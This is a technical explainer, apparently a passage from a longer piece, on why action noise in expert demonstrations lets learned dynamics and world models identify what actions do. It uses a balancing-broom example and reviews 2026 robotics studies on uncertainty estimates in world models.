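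More demonstrations of the same kind reduce the error in the estimate of 0.5 from about 0.04 after 400 steps to about 0.004 after 40,000, but b remains completely unknown. Testing on held-out expert recordings doesn't expose the problem, since all three models predict those equally well.

A training algorithm will still return a pair of numbers. Many algorithms favour small coefficients, and the pair with the smallest a² + b² that fits the data is about (0.34, −0.23). The learned model would then predict that a push has the opposite effect to its real one.

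The same problem arises with nonlinear models. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) consider any predictor f(x, u) that receives a state and an action. If every recorded action follows a rule u = π(x), then the predictor h(x) = f(x, π(x)), which takes only the state, makes exactly the same predictions on the recordings. A model that ignores actions can therefore fit the data as well as the best model that uses them. They note that training won't necessarily produce such a model.

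Real recordings often contain variation that helps. Suppose a second expert balances the same broom more gently, with u = −0.3x. Those recordings give a − 0.3b = 0.9, and subtracting the first equation leaves 0.4b = 0.4, so b = 1. An expert with an unsteady hand also provides variation, by taking slightly different actions at the same tilt.

A wider range of states alone is not enough to determine b. A draught six times as strong would spread the tilts to about 0.35, as far as action noise of σ = 0.3 does, but b would remain unknown because the expert would still answer every tilt with −0.7 times its size.

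This matters for safety methods that rely on a learned action effect. *CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains a model in which the change in state is f(s) + g(s)·action, where s is the state and g plays the role of b. Before each step, a safety filter uses the model to find the smallest correction to the action that keeps the system within its limits. The training data come from earlier runs or demonstrations, and the paper asks that they cover enough states. But suppose such a filter used the pair (0.5, 0) and had to keep the broom's next tilt below 0.3. At a tilt of 0.5 with no push, it would predict 0.25 and make no correction, while the real broom would tilt to 0.6.

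### How the noise reveals the effect

With action noise ε of standard deviation σ, the next tilt becomes

next x = 0.5x + b·ε + w

The expert's pushes are still an exact multiple of the tilt, but the random ones are independent of it. After subtracting 0.5x, the learner can compare what remains with the random push. The least-squares estimate of b from n steps is

b̂ = Σ εᵢ·(next xᵢ − 0.5xᵢ) / Σ εᵢ²

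Since the term in brackets equals b·εᵢ + wᵢ, the error is

b̂ − b = Σ εᵢwᵢ / Σ εᵢ²

If the natural disturbance has standard deviation s, the numerator has a standard deviation of σs√n, and the denominator is close to nσ². The typical error in b is therefore

s / (σ√n)

The learner has to estimate the 0.5 from the same data, but this hardly affects the error in b because the random pushes are unrelated to the tilt. Once b is known, a follows from a = 0.5 + 0.7b. With s = 0.05, the errors are:

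| Noise σ | Error in b after 400 steps | Error in a after 400 steps | Steps needed for an error of 0.025 in b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | Unlimited | No number is enough |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.026 | 400 |
| 0.3 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 44 |

An untouched broom falls if a is above 1. With σ = 0.01, the data are barely enough to tell whether it falls, because the true value of a, 1.2, is only about one standard error above 1. With σ = 0.1, the data leave no real doubt that it does.

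Halving the noise means recording four times as many steps for the same accuracy. In this linear example, the longer recording with gentler noise also adds the same total squared deviation to the broom's path as the shorter one with stronger noise. In real systems, though, the effect of a push can change with its size, so a model trained with gentle noise has to extrapolate from the effects of small changes to the expert's action to the effects of large ones.

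### Why the recording needs both actions

A cloned policy needs the intended action, but a dynamics model needs the executed one. Suppose the file contains only intended actions. Each is exactly −0.7 times the tilt, so the data again determine only a − 0.7b, even though the noise really moved the broom. With σ = 0.1, the unexplained part of each step is b·ε + w, which has a standard deviation of

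√(0.1² + 0.05²) = 0.112

The model would treat all of this as randomness in the world and estimate that randomness at more than twice its true value of 0.05. Recording more data of the same kind would not lower this estimate, so aleatoric uncertainty would appear high only because the file is missing a column.

If the file contains only executed actions, the dynamics model has the correct inputs, but the policy's labels contain the noise. Engineers should therefore record both the intended and the executed actions. Recording the intended action and the noise is not always enough to recover the executed action, because the motor's limits may clip their sum.

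*Learning What Actions Change* (2026) describes a robot recording procedure in which the computer saves the policy's command, the noise before any clipping, and the command after clipping. The dynamics model takes the clipped command as input, and a separate part of the training uses the noise.

### Identification in closed loop

Control engineers faced this problem in factories, where turning off a controller to run an experiment can be dangerous or expensive. They call estimating a model from recordings *system identification*. In *closed-loop identification*, the controller keeps running and plays the same role as the expert here. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström treated the subject systematically in 1977. The usual remedy is to add a test signal to the controller's commands, and action noise serves as that signal for the expert.

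Parameters that engineers could determine in open loop may be impossible to separate in closed loop, as *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) illustrates with a simple process. It adds that whether they can be separated depends on what engineers already know about the process and the controller, and on which inputs they can disturb. *Identifiability of linear dynamic networks* (2016) extends the theory to networks of connected systems, and gives an example in which outside signals at two more points make the whole model identifiable.

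A more complicated controller can sometimes replace the test signal. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019), a paper on modeling electrical loads, cites the general rule that the feedback should be of sufficiently high order, which roughly means using enough past measurements. Suppose the broom's expert reacts one step late and pushes by −0.7 times the previous tilt. The next tilt is then 1.2 times the current tilt minus 0.7 times the previous one. Because the current and previous tilts are not in a fixed ratio, a learner can estimate both coefficients and obtain a and b without added noise, provided it knows that the broom itself has no such delay.

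According to the 2019 work, the outside disturbances should also be large compared with the internal ones, which matches the ratio σ/s in the error formula, and a wrong model of the internal disturbance biases the result. For example, if draughts last for several steps, a tilt to the right tends to coincide with more draught to the right, and the estimate of a includes some of the draught's effect. The estimate of b remains unbiased because the computer draws the random pushes independently of the draught.

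Any amount of noise is enough for identifiability alone. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) proves this kind of result for a standard class of linear models whose controller holds a constant target. A bounded test signal, such as random pushes of +0.1 or −0.1, makes the recording informative enough if the signal is persistently exciting of a high enough order, a condition that sets no minimum on the signal's size.

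The size of the noise determines how accurate the estimates are, and the accuracy needed depends on their purpose. Suppose an engineer uses the estimates to design a controller that should cancel the broom's tilt in one step, u = −(â/b̂)x. If a − 0.7b is known to be 0.5, this controller multiplies the real tilt by 0.5 − 0.5/b̂ at each step. A perfect estimate makes this factor zero, and the broom stays up as long as b̂ is above 1/3. With 400 steps, the chance that b̂ falls below 1/3 is about 0.4 per cent for σ = 0.01 and about 9 per cent for σ = 0.005. Noise of 0.01 is therefore usually enough to design a working controller, although it is too little to establish clearly that the broom would fall without one.

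### World models trained mostly on successes

Large world models, which predict video from a starting image and a sequence of robot commands, have far too many parameters for this kind of analysis, so researchers test them by changing the commands and comparing the prediction with what really happens. Several 2026 studies did this with models trained mostly on successful demonstrations.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, altered successful command sequences so that the task should fail, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object early. They kept the starting image the same and measured how often the predicted video showed the failure. Further training on successful recordings of a humanoid robot raised the task completion score of DreamDojo, a world model with 2 billion parameters, from 14 to 92 for normal commands, but lowered its score for preserving failures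 from 48.7 to 23.1. A version with 14 billion parameters did worse on failures, scoring 12.8 both before and after this training.

Part of the drop in the smaller model may occur simply because a model that rarely completes a task under good commands will also rarely show a false success under bad ones. Yang and colleagues used AI models as judges, which agreed with human experts in over 85 per cent of cases.

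Xu and colleagues ran every altered sequence in a simulator to check whether it really failed. They tested a robot model that rates each sequence's expected success from 0 to 1. After further training on the standard data, the model rated 80 per cent of 484 verified failures above 0.5. The chance that it rated a random success above a random failure was 0.495, so it separated the two no better than guessing.

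They then trained the model on altered sequences with their true outcomes, including alterations that had not caused a failure. The share of failures that the model valued above 0.5 fell to between 30 and 43 per cent in four training runs. In the main run, the chance of ranking a success above a failure rose to 0.743. The model also became somewhat too pessimistic, valuing 38 per cent of successful sequences at 0.5 or less, up from 31 per cent.

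Xu and colleagues compared training on 140 altered demonstrations with training on 140 ordinary failures of a robot policy, keeping the successful examples and the amount of training the same. The average gap in value between successful and failing sequences was 0.124 with the altered demonstrations and 0.014 with the ordinary failures. An altered demonstration follows the successful one exactly until the change, so the training data contains two different actions taken from the same situation. Action noise also provides this contrast, but in a less targeted way. The two sets of failures also differed in type and timing, so the shared beginning may not fully explain the larger gap.

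The improvement also appeared on a real robot arm moving a cup. Before the repair, human raters judged that 8 of 15 predicted videos of failing sequences showed a success, and after it they judged that none did. But the better predictions did not improve control. In the simulator, the robot succeeded 96.6 per cent of the time with the extra data and 96.8 per cent without it. Using the repaired model to choose the best of several proposed actions brought no clear benefit either.

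### Where models ignore the action

A learned model should respond better to actions in situations where the expert's actions vary more. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AnyGoal* by replacing the recorded action with others and measuring how much the model's prediction changed. Across four tasks, predictions changed less in regions where the expert's goal strongly constrained its actions. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block, for instance, the expert almost always moves towards the block when far from it. Small changes in a prediction are not necessarily wrong, since some actions have little effect.

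Nam and colleagues therefore also tested accuracy under new goals. They built tasks in which each state variable and each action stayed within the range seen in training, but their combinations were rare in the training data. For example, a model trained on pushing the block had to predict movements that avoid the block. To rule out problems with vision, they gave some models the true positions instead of images.

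Even then, prediction errors often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000 in tasks that involve contact, but far less for movement through free space. One explanation is that a motor command has much the same effect anywhere in free space, so a model can learn the effect in one place and apply it in another. The broom is like this, because b is the same at every tilt. But when a gripper touches an object, the effect depends on exactly where they meet, so the model needs data from similar contacts.

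### A direct test of action noise

Few studies directly compare dynamics models trained with and without Gaussian action noise. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026) did so in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, using two simulated robot-arm tasks, pushing a cube and inserting a peg into a box. They started from a published world model and retrained only the part that predicts the next state. They trained each version on 100,000 steps of data from one of three sources: an expert policy, the same expert with Gaussian noise added to its actions, or a regular grid of positions across the workspace.

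For the test, they changed one action, continued the simulation, and recorded the resulting difference in the state. They repeated this 34,400 times per task and compared the true difference with the predicted one. The error is the size of the mismatch divided by the size of the true difference, averaged so that larger effects count for more. A perfect model scores 0, and a model that predicts no difference scores 1. The table gives the results for changes of size 0.2.

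| Task | Training data | State error, 5 steps | Action-effect error, 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Expert | 0.039 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| | Expert with noise | 0.033 | 1.31 | 0.62 | 1.31 |
| | Grid | 0.135 | 1.42 | 2.28 | 3.65 |
| Peg | Expert | 0.154 | 0.89 | 1.39 | 2.23 |
| | Expert with noise | 0.120 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 1.43 |
| | Grid | 0.218 | 0.98 | 1.53 | 1.98 |

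After five steps, noise reduced the action-effect error by about 14 per cent in the pushing task and 46 per cent in the peg task. The peg model trained without noise did worse than one that ignored the changed action. This was hard to see from ordinary prediction error. After one step in the peg task, both models had a state error of 0.025, but their action-effect errors were 0.89 and 0.65. As the broom example would suggest, models that agree along the expert's path can disagree elsewhere.

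On the pushing task, the noisy data gave worse results both after one step and after ten, when the error exceeded 1. Gaggar and colleagues suggest that the model exaggerated the effects of small changes. The one-step result is harder to interpret because the method of reading positions out of the model would give an error of 0.58 even if the predictions were perfect. Gaggar and colleagues used several noise levels but do not report their sizes, so the experiment can't be used to test the formula s/(σ√n).

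The grid data gave the worst results in nearly every comparison, although they covered the workspace most evenly. Gaggar and colleagues think 100,000 steps were spread too thinly. Noise around an expert's path concentrates the same number of steps where the robot is likely to go.

### Evidence that expert data can be enough

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, found no clear disadvantage to expert data. They trained a model on 200 simulated tasks, then adapted it to ten new ones using 50 recordings per task from different sources. To test whether the model used the actions, they shuffled the actions among recordings and divided the resulting prediction error by the original error. A ratio near 1 means the model ignores the actions. The ratio was 2.04 after training on expert recordings, 2.00 after random actions and 2.42 after recordings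 of people playing freely.

The first round of training probably explains much of this. It included random actions and experts with Gaussian or correlated noise, and the recordings often switched back to the expert after a noisy stretch. The model may therefore have learned how to use actions before it received any expert data from the new tasks. The ranking also depended on the test, with expert data giving the highest ratio of these three on expert recordings and the lowest on human play.

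Another weakness of the shuffling test is that, on expert data alone, it detects whether a model depends on the action but not whether that dependence is correct. In the broom example, shuffling the actions in clean expert data raises the true model's mean squared error by a factor of about 2.3. It raises the error by exactly the same factor for the false model (−0.2, −1), in which every push works backwards.

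### Getting more from noisy data

A large model trained on noisy data can still learn the effect of actions poorly. *Learning What Actions Change* trained video models on recordings of a robot handling objects without a set task, with correlated noise added to its commands. It tested the models by running several robot policies both on a real arm and inside the predicted videos. With ordinary training, the correlation between real and predicted success rates was 0.468 for DreamDojo.

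An additional training term raised it to 0.790. The term relies on the computer having chosen the noise independently of the scene. In the broom example, the average of ε times the next tilt is bσ², whatever the expert and the draught do, so this average isolates the effect of the push. For video, the term multiplies simple features of the noise, such as its sum over a short window, by features of the resulting video, and penalises the model if the averages of these products differ between real and generated videos. If a model moves an object left when the real one moves right, its average has the wrong sign.

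When *Learning What Actions Change* instead paired each video with noise from another episode, the generated videos were worse than with ordinary training. The correct pairing therefore matters, which is another reason to save the noise. In a simulated planning test, choosing among proposed actions at random succeeded in 46.7 per cent of runs, compared with 60.0 per cent using the ordinary model and 68.3 per cent using the model trained with the new term. All the models learned from the same noisy recordings, so these results measure the benefit of the training term, not the noise. The correlations are also rough because they rest on four policy checkpoints and two tasks per robot, with 12 episodes each.

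It is still uncertain whether predicting the effects of actions more accurately leads to better planning. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports a correlation of at least 0.94 between planning success and how well a model separates the results of different actions. However, that correlation covers only five classes of model, and Xu and colleagues found that predictions improved without any improvement in control.

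Some projects already add noise routinely. *World Action Planner* (2026) uses 100 recordings per task, of which 40 are clean, 40 have noise of σ = 0.08 and 20 have σ = 0.16. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a training set for the block-pushing task, made by replaying each of 185 expert demonstrations in a simulator once as recorded and 100 times with noise.

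The expert doesn't have to take part again when a fixed list of commands is replayed with noise. But nobody corrects the deviations, so the recordings contain no recoveries for a policy to copy. With an unstable system such as the broom, most replays would end in a fall. The method suits dynamics models of systems that tolerate small errors.

Even perfect data of this sort can't always show what would have happened if a different action had been taken. For example, if a boat drifts off course in an unknown current, the data may not show where it would have ended up in that same current with a different rudder angle. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that recordings of single outcomes can't answer such questions in general, because no recording contains two actions under the same hidden disturbance. The broom is an exception, since a push adds the same amount to the tilt in any draught.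 An agent choosing its next action doesn't need to answer these questions, because it can't know the coming disturbance and only needs to predict the range of likely results.

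## How uncertainty estimates depend on the noise in the data

Action noise makes a dynamics model more accurate and also determines where it is accurate. An ideal uncertainty estimate would give, for each prediction, the typical error caused by too little data of the right kind. We can calculate this error exactly for the balancing broom. Neural networks require rougher methods, and three studies from 2026 found serious faults in those methods.

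### The ideal estimate for the broom

The expert answers a tilt x with the push −0.7x, so any action u differs from the expert's by u + 0.7x. In terms of this difference, the model's prediction is

predicted next x = ĉ·x + b̂·(u + 0.7x)

Here ĉ estimates a − 0.7b, whose true value is 0.5, and b̂ estimates the effect of a push. After n recorded steps, the error in b̂ has a variance of s²/(nσ²), where s is the standard deviation of the natural disturbance. The same calculation gives s²/(nσₓ²) for ĉ, where σₓ is the spread of the recorded tilts. The two errors are nearly independent because the computer drew the random pushes without regard to the tilt. Multiplying each variance by the square of its factor and adding them gives

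epistemic variance at (x, u) = s² · [x²/(nσₓ²) + (u + 0.7x)²/(nσ²)]

Uncertainty grows with the distance between the action and the expert's action, measured in units of σ, and with the size of the tilt, measured in units of the recorded spread. The table gives the square root of this variance for a tilt of 0.3, with s = 0.05 and n = 400.

| Push at a tilt of 0.3 | σ = 0 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
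| −0.21 (the expert's) | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| 0 | Unlimited | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| +0.3 | Unlimited | 0.014 | 0.005 |

Even a perfect model would miss the next tilt by about 0.05 because of the natural disturbance. This aleatoric uncertainty is the same in every cell and hides most of the epistemic uncertainty. With σ = 0.1, the total standard deviation is 0.050 for the expert's push and 0.052 for the push of +0.3, so an estimate of the total would hardly distinguish a familiar action from an unfamiliar one. The difference still matters, because the disturbance averages out over many steps while an error in b̂ is the same every time.

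### How far the trusted region reaches

Suppose an agent trusts the model wherever the epistemic standard deviation is at most 0.01. For an upright broom (x = 0), the condition is

0.05·|u| / (σ·√400) ≤ 0.01

which gives |u| ≤ 4σ. The trusted region reaches 0.04 on either side of the expert's action with σ = 0.01, and 0.4 with σ = 0.1. Since its width is proportional to σ√n, ten times the noise widens it as much as a hundred times the data.

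At other tilts, the boundary is an ellipse around the expert's line u = −0.7x. It consists of the points where

√[x²/σₓ² + (u + 0.7x)²/σ²] = 4

The left side is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of the data in units of the data's spread in each direction. For this model, the ideal epistemic variance is s²/n times the square of that distance.

All of this relies on the model being linear. The formula assumes that a push of 1 has ten times the effect of a push of 0.1, so the model can learn the effect of large pushes from small ones. Suppose the motor can't push harder than 0.5. In 40,000 steps with σ = 0.1, the random pushes will probably never reach that limit, yet the formula extends the trusted region to a push of 4. For a push of 1, the model predicts a tilt of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.0025. The real broom tilts by 0.5, so the error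 is 200 times the predicted standard deviation.

### Uncertainty that returns outside the data

A Gaussian process can assume only that similar inputs have similar outputs, without assuming a straight line. Its *length scale* ℓ sets how close inputs must be to count as similar. In this example, the broom is upright before each push, and before any data the next tilt has a standard deviation of 1 for every push. A common choice for the correlation between the outputs of two pushes a distance d apart is e^(−d²/(2ℓ²)). With ℓ = 0.3, the correlation is 0.61 for pushes 0.3 apart and 0.14 for pushes 0.6 apart.

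After m measurements of the same push, the variance at a distance d from it is

1 − e^(−d²/ℓ²) / (1 + s²/m)

Close to the measured push, the fraction is almost 1 and little variance remains. Far from it, the fraction falls to 0 and the variance returns to its starting value of 1. The table gives standard deviations after three measurements, first with all three at the expert's push of 0 and then with one each at −0.3, 0 and +0.3. The last column is for a linear model with a single unknown, b.

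| Push | Gaussian process, all at 0 | Gaussian process, −0.3, 0 and +0.3 | Linear model, −0.3, 0 and +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

Spreading out the pushes slightly reduces accuracy at the expert's action but greatly improves it at 0.3. Beyond the last measured push, the Gaussian process quickly becomes as uncertain as it was before it saw any data, while the linear model's uncertainty grows only slowly.

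For such a model, the advantage of increasing the noise over collecting more data is even larger than the linear formula suggests. Ten times the noise makes the recorded range ten times as wide. Going from 400 steps to 40,000 extends it by only about a third, because Gaussian noise has thin tails, although the extra steps also fill the range more densely.

The length scale ℓ is an assumption too. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.2 lowers the uncertainty at a push of 0.3 in the first column from 0.80 to 0.25 without any new data. Engineers usually fit ℓ to the recordings, but clean recordings contain no information about how the outcome changes with the push at a given tilt.

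### Ensembles of networks

Neural networks have too many parameters to calculate their uncertainty exactly, so a common method is to train several and compare their predictions. PETS (Chua, Calandra, McAllister and Levine, 2018) did this with networks that each predict a whole distribution. In *Biased Dreams* (2026), Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues describe such ensembles as the typical choice for models that work with a robot's positions and speeds instead of images.

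Each network i outputs a mean μᵢ and a variance vᵢ for the next state. If y is the recorded next state, training minimises the average of

½ ln v + (y − μ)²/(2v)

As with DART's formula for the noise level, the best v equals the average squared error, here the error that the network can't remove. The ensemble's total variance then splits into two parts:

total variance = average of the vᵢ + variance of the μᵢ

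The aleatoric estimate is the average of the variances v that the networks predict, and the epistemic estimate is the variance of their mean predictions. If five networks predict mean tilts of 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13, each with v = 0.05², the aleatoric standard deviation is 0.05 and the epistemic standard deviation is 0.014. If they predict −0.2, 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 for another action, the epistemic standard deviation is 0.38.

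The split depends on the training loss. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined the published code of RWM-U, an ensemble of five predictors for the four-legged robot ANYmal. Instead of minimising the expression above, the code draws a random sample from each predicted distribution and minimises the sample's squared error. This error averages (μ − y)² + v, which is smallest at v = 0 however random the environment is. In the published model, the predicted standard deviation was 1,827 times smaller than the average one-step prediction error. RWM-U's creators had taken the low value as a sign that the robot's environment was hardly random.

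Singh tested this explanation on artificial data with known noise that varied in size by a factor of 25. With the sampled error, the predicted standard deviation settled at a nearly constant value, about 22 times smaller than the true level. With the correct loss, it came within a few per cent of the true level on average but captured only part of the variation. The mistake seems to be rare, since only one of ten public code bases with the same kind of variance output trains that output on the sampled error, and only as an option.

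### Dropout, distances and counts

*Dropout* gets several predictions from one network by switching off a random set of its units on each pass. The variance between passes serves as the epistemic estimate, and the network needs a separate variance output for the aleatoric part. The spread depends on the dropout rate, which the engineer chooses. If a model predicts the upright broom's next tilt with the single weight b = 1, and dropout removes that weight on 10 per cent of passes, the predictions for a push u have a standard deviation of 0.3·|u|, whether the model learned from 400 steps or 40,000. Larger networks behave in more complicated ways, but their spread may also fail to shrink as it should with more data.

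Distance measures compare the input with the training data, without using the model's predictions. Examples are the Mahalanobis distance and the distance to the fiftieth nearest training example. A third method, random network distillation, trains a network to copy the output of a fixed random network on the training inputs. A large copying error on a new input suggests that the input is unfamiliar. These methods estimate only epistemic uncertainty, and their scores are not errors in physical units. The scores also depend on which features are used. Some methods use only the state, so they would give every push at a tilt of 0.3 the same score.

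The simplest density measure is a count. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, define the *doubt* of a state and action as

doubt = W / (W + N)

where N is how often the data contain that state and action together, and W is a constant, usually 2. Eight visits give a doubt of 0.2, and a pair that never occurred has a doubt of 1. This is true even if the state and the action are each common on their own, which is often the case in clean expert data. A broom expert often meets a tilt of 0.1 and often pushes by 0.07, but never pushes by +0.07 at a tilt of +0.1.

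N can't be counted for images because no two are identical, so Wen and colleagues trained a network, LucidWM, to output an amount of evidence in its place. An extra training term pulls this amount towards zero, so it should stay high only where recorded transitions support it. They also show that ordinary training doesn't determine the amount of evidence, because a 90 per cent prediction has the same loss whether ten examples support it or ten thousand.

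### What happens if the recording omits the noise

All these estimates go wrong if the file contains only the expert's intended actions, because the random pushes then look like randomness in the world. The table compares the two kinds of recording for the broom after 400 steps. The epistemic columns are for an upright broom and a push of 0.4.

| Noise σ | Aleatoric, noise recorded | Aleatoric, noise missing | Epistemic, noise recorded | Epistemic, noise missing |
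|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.112 | 0.010 | Unlimited |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.304 | 0.003 | Unlimited |

If the file includes the executed actions, more noise lowers the epistemic uncertainty and doesn't change the aleatoric estimate. If the file omits them, more noise only inflates the aleatoric estimate. An ensemble would then learn large variances vᵢ near the expert's actions, and its members would agree on them. An agent using these estimates would leave a wide safety margin for a disturbance that ends when the computer stops adding noise. A distance measure would treat every action off the expert's line as completely new, even though many of them had been applied to the broom.

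Recording the executed action in the wrong row is worse. Suppose each tilt is paired with the push from one step earlier. The current tilt already reflects that push, so the push doesn't help predict the next tilt, and the model learns that pushes have no effect. With σ = 0.1 and 400 steps, it estimates b as 0 with a standard error of 0.04, although the true value is 1. The formula doesn't reveal the mistake because the data now vary in every direction.

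Singh found this kind of shift in RWM-U's published evaluation code, but not in its training code. Feeding the model the previous action at each step raised its error by 55 per cent after one step and 37 per cent over 32 steps.

### Why models can agree and be wrong

An ensemble's disagreement is informative only if something makes its members differ where they lack data. Suppose several linear models start from random values of a and b and learn from clean recordings of the broom. They learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a and b to reduce the error. Clean data determine only a − 0.7b, so training moves a − 0.7b to 0.5 and leaves 0.7a + b at its random starting value.

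For a tilt of 0.3 and no push, these models predict 0.10 on average, while the true answer is 0.36, an error of 0.26. Their predictions differ by about 0.017 if the starting values have a standard deviation of 0.1, and by about 0.17 if the standard deviation is 1. The disagreement grows with the distance from the expert's action, so it ranks actions correctly, but its size depends on how the engineer chose the starting values and not on the error.

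If the training method favours small coefficients, the models all end up near the same pair, (0.34, −0.23). If each model trains on its own random resample of 400 clean steps, their predictions differ by only 0.009, about a thirtieth of the error. Action noise would remove the cause of the problem, and resampling would then make the disagreement match the ideal formula.

Large networks are far less predictable than this, but the members of an ensemble usually share an architecture, a data set and a training method, and may extrapolate in the same way. Singh adds that disagreement between members can't reveal an error they all share, such as one caused by a model too simple for the task.

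### Right order, wrong size

The three 2026 studies tested whether the uncertainty estimates from existing estimators track real errors. They didn't vary the action noise in the training data, so they don't directly test how the estimates depend on σ.

Singh ran the published RWM-U model on ten 20-second recordings of the robot walking, split into 20 non-overlapping stretches. The model predicted the robot's state step by step from the recorded actions, and Singh compared the error with the disagreement. Over 100 steps, or two seconds, their rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 means the same order. The disagreement ranked errors better than the number of steps predicted ahead did.

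The uncertainty estimates were far too small. If they were the right size and the errors were normally distributed, 68 per cent of true values would lie within one standard deviation of the prediction. The table gives the actual share, averaged over all steps up to each length, and the factor by which the estimates would have to grow to reach 68 per cent.

| Steps predicted | Share within one standard deviation | Factor needed |
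|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 6.6 |
| 100 | 4.6% | 31 |
| 368 | 3.6% | 42 |

One cause is that each of the five predictors shares 89 per cent of its parameters with the others. When Singh trained five separate models, the proportion within one standard deviation over 100 steps rose from 8 to 15 per cent on recordings held out from training. Separate models also have more parameters in total, which may explain part of the gain.

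Another cause is that RWM-U averages the outputs of its five predictors after every step and gives all five this average as their next input. This prevents the differences between them from building up, while the error they have in common still can. Letting each predictor continue from its own output raised the share for the published model from 4.6 to 33 per cent.

Multiplying the uncertainty estimates by a separate factor for each prediction length brought the share of values within one standard deviation to 68 per cent on recordings that Singh hadn't used to choose the factors. Large errors were still too common, since only 84 per cent of values fell within two standard deviations instead of 95. The published model may also have trained on these recordings. For models tested on recordings they had never seen, the factors worked in only 72 of 180 cases.

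The high rank correlation also needs careful interpretation, because disagreement was better at identifying which predictions would go wrong than when they would. In the 368-step test, Singh found an ordinary correlation between disagreement and error of 0.88 when comparing the averages of whole stretches, and 0.42 after removing differences between stretches and the general growth of error over time. All the results come from one robot with one way of walking.

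### Predictions that drift back to familiar states

An uncertainty estimate can be accurate for each single step and still fail to reflect the error of a long prediction. Berger and colleagues studied this in recurrent state space models, which compress camera images into an internal state and predict how that state changes. Dreamer, a widely used method for learning behaviour inside a world model, relies on these models.

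They trained five models on each of four simulated tasks and added an ensemble of five predictors for the internal state. For each trained model, they chose the ten starting states with the least disagreement among the predictors and the ten with the most. From each state they ran ten 50-step predictions, with a policy choosing the actions. They translated the internal states into body positions, ran the same actions in the real simulator, and measured the distance between predicted and true positions.

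Errors built up from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states, but the disagreement didn't rise with them. It stayed low throughout from familiar states, and it started high from unfamiliar ones but soon fell to the same level. Choosing the most extreme values partly explains the fall, since some were probably high by chance, but that choice doesn't explain why the error kept growing.

Berger and colleagues attribute the result to a pull towards familiar internal states. A prediction that starts somewhere unusual moves back to where the training data are dense, even if the real robot doesn't. The five predictors agree there, so each further step looks reliable. They report the pull as an observation from plots of the predicted paths. In the one ensemble they examined that predicts positions and speeds directly, unfamiliar starts instead led to unstable predictions with high uncertainty.

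The broom can fail in the same way with the false model (0.5, 0), in which every tilt halves by itself. If the broom starts at a tilt of 0.3 and nobody touches it, this model predicts 0.15, then 0.075, then 0.038. Each predicted tilt is closer to the centre of the data, so the estimated uncertainty shrinks. Meanwhile the real tilt grows to 0.36, 0.43 and 0.52.

The pull toward familiar states can also make the predictions too optimistic. In Berger and colleagues' tests, over 5,000 predictions per setting, the models consistently overestimated the reward, but predicted it accurately when they received a new image at each step. The overestimates probably arise because a trained agent's data contain mostly good behaviour, so the familiar states that the models drift back to are mostly successful ones. The agents had collected their own data with added exploration noise, but this wasn't enough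 to prevent the overestimates.

### Unfamiliar actions and places

Wen and colleagues tested whether uncertainty estimates change when a model is given actions outside its training data. They replaced the actions in predicted sequences with random ones and divided each estimate by its value under the original actions, so a ratio of 1 means the estimate did not change. They compared LucidWM with existing estimators on four world models, and the table gives the ratios for a simulated two-legged walker.

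| Estimator | DreamerV3 | R2-Dreamer | EMERALD | OC-STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one prediction | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.55 | 2.74 |
| Disagreement of five predictors | 1.04 | 1.33 | 1.53 | 4.18 |
| Dropout, 20 passes | 1.02 | 1.31 | 0.05 | 4.37 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.06 | 2.45 | 2.08 | 1.08 |
| Fiftieth nearest neighbour | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.42 | 0.93 |
| LucidWM's doubt | 1.30 | 3.11 | 3.13 | 5.62 |

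Entropy measures how spread out a single prediction is. None of the existing estimators responded strongly to random actions on all four models. With EMERALD, dropout's uncertainty estimate fell by 95 per cent when the actions became random, so the model appeared more certain. The ratio between an estimate's levels on random and familiar actions is an imperfect measure, because an estimate that is normally high can have a ratio near 1 and still separate the two kinds of action if it rarely varies otherwise.

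In a second test, which didn't depend on such ratios, Wen and colleagues trained agents in a maze with one sealed room, then opened the door and measured how often an image from the new room received a higher uncertainty than a familiar one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. With DreamerV3, LucidWM's uncertainty estimate was higher for the new room 77 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the disagreement of three separately trained models. The new room had the same kind of walls as the rest of the maze, and most existing estimates gave it a lower uncertainty than familiar places. The results again varied between models. With EMERALD, the disagreement of five predictors reached 83 per cent and LucidWM's estimate 96 per cent.

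LucidWM's uncertainty estimate can't be read as an error in physical units. Between 48,000 and 180,000 steps of experience in one training run, the estimate for a one-step prediction roughly halved, while the actual error fell about 25-fold.

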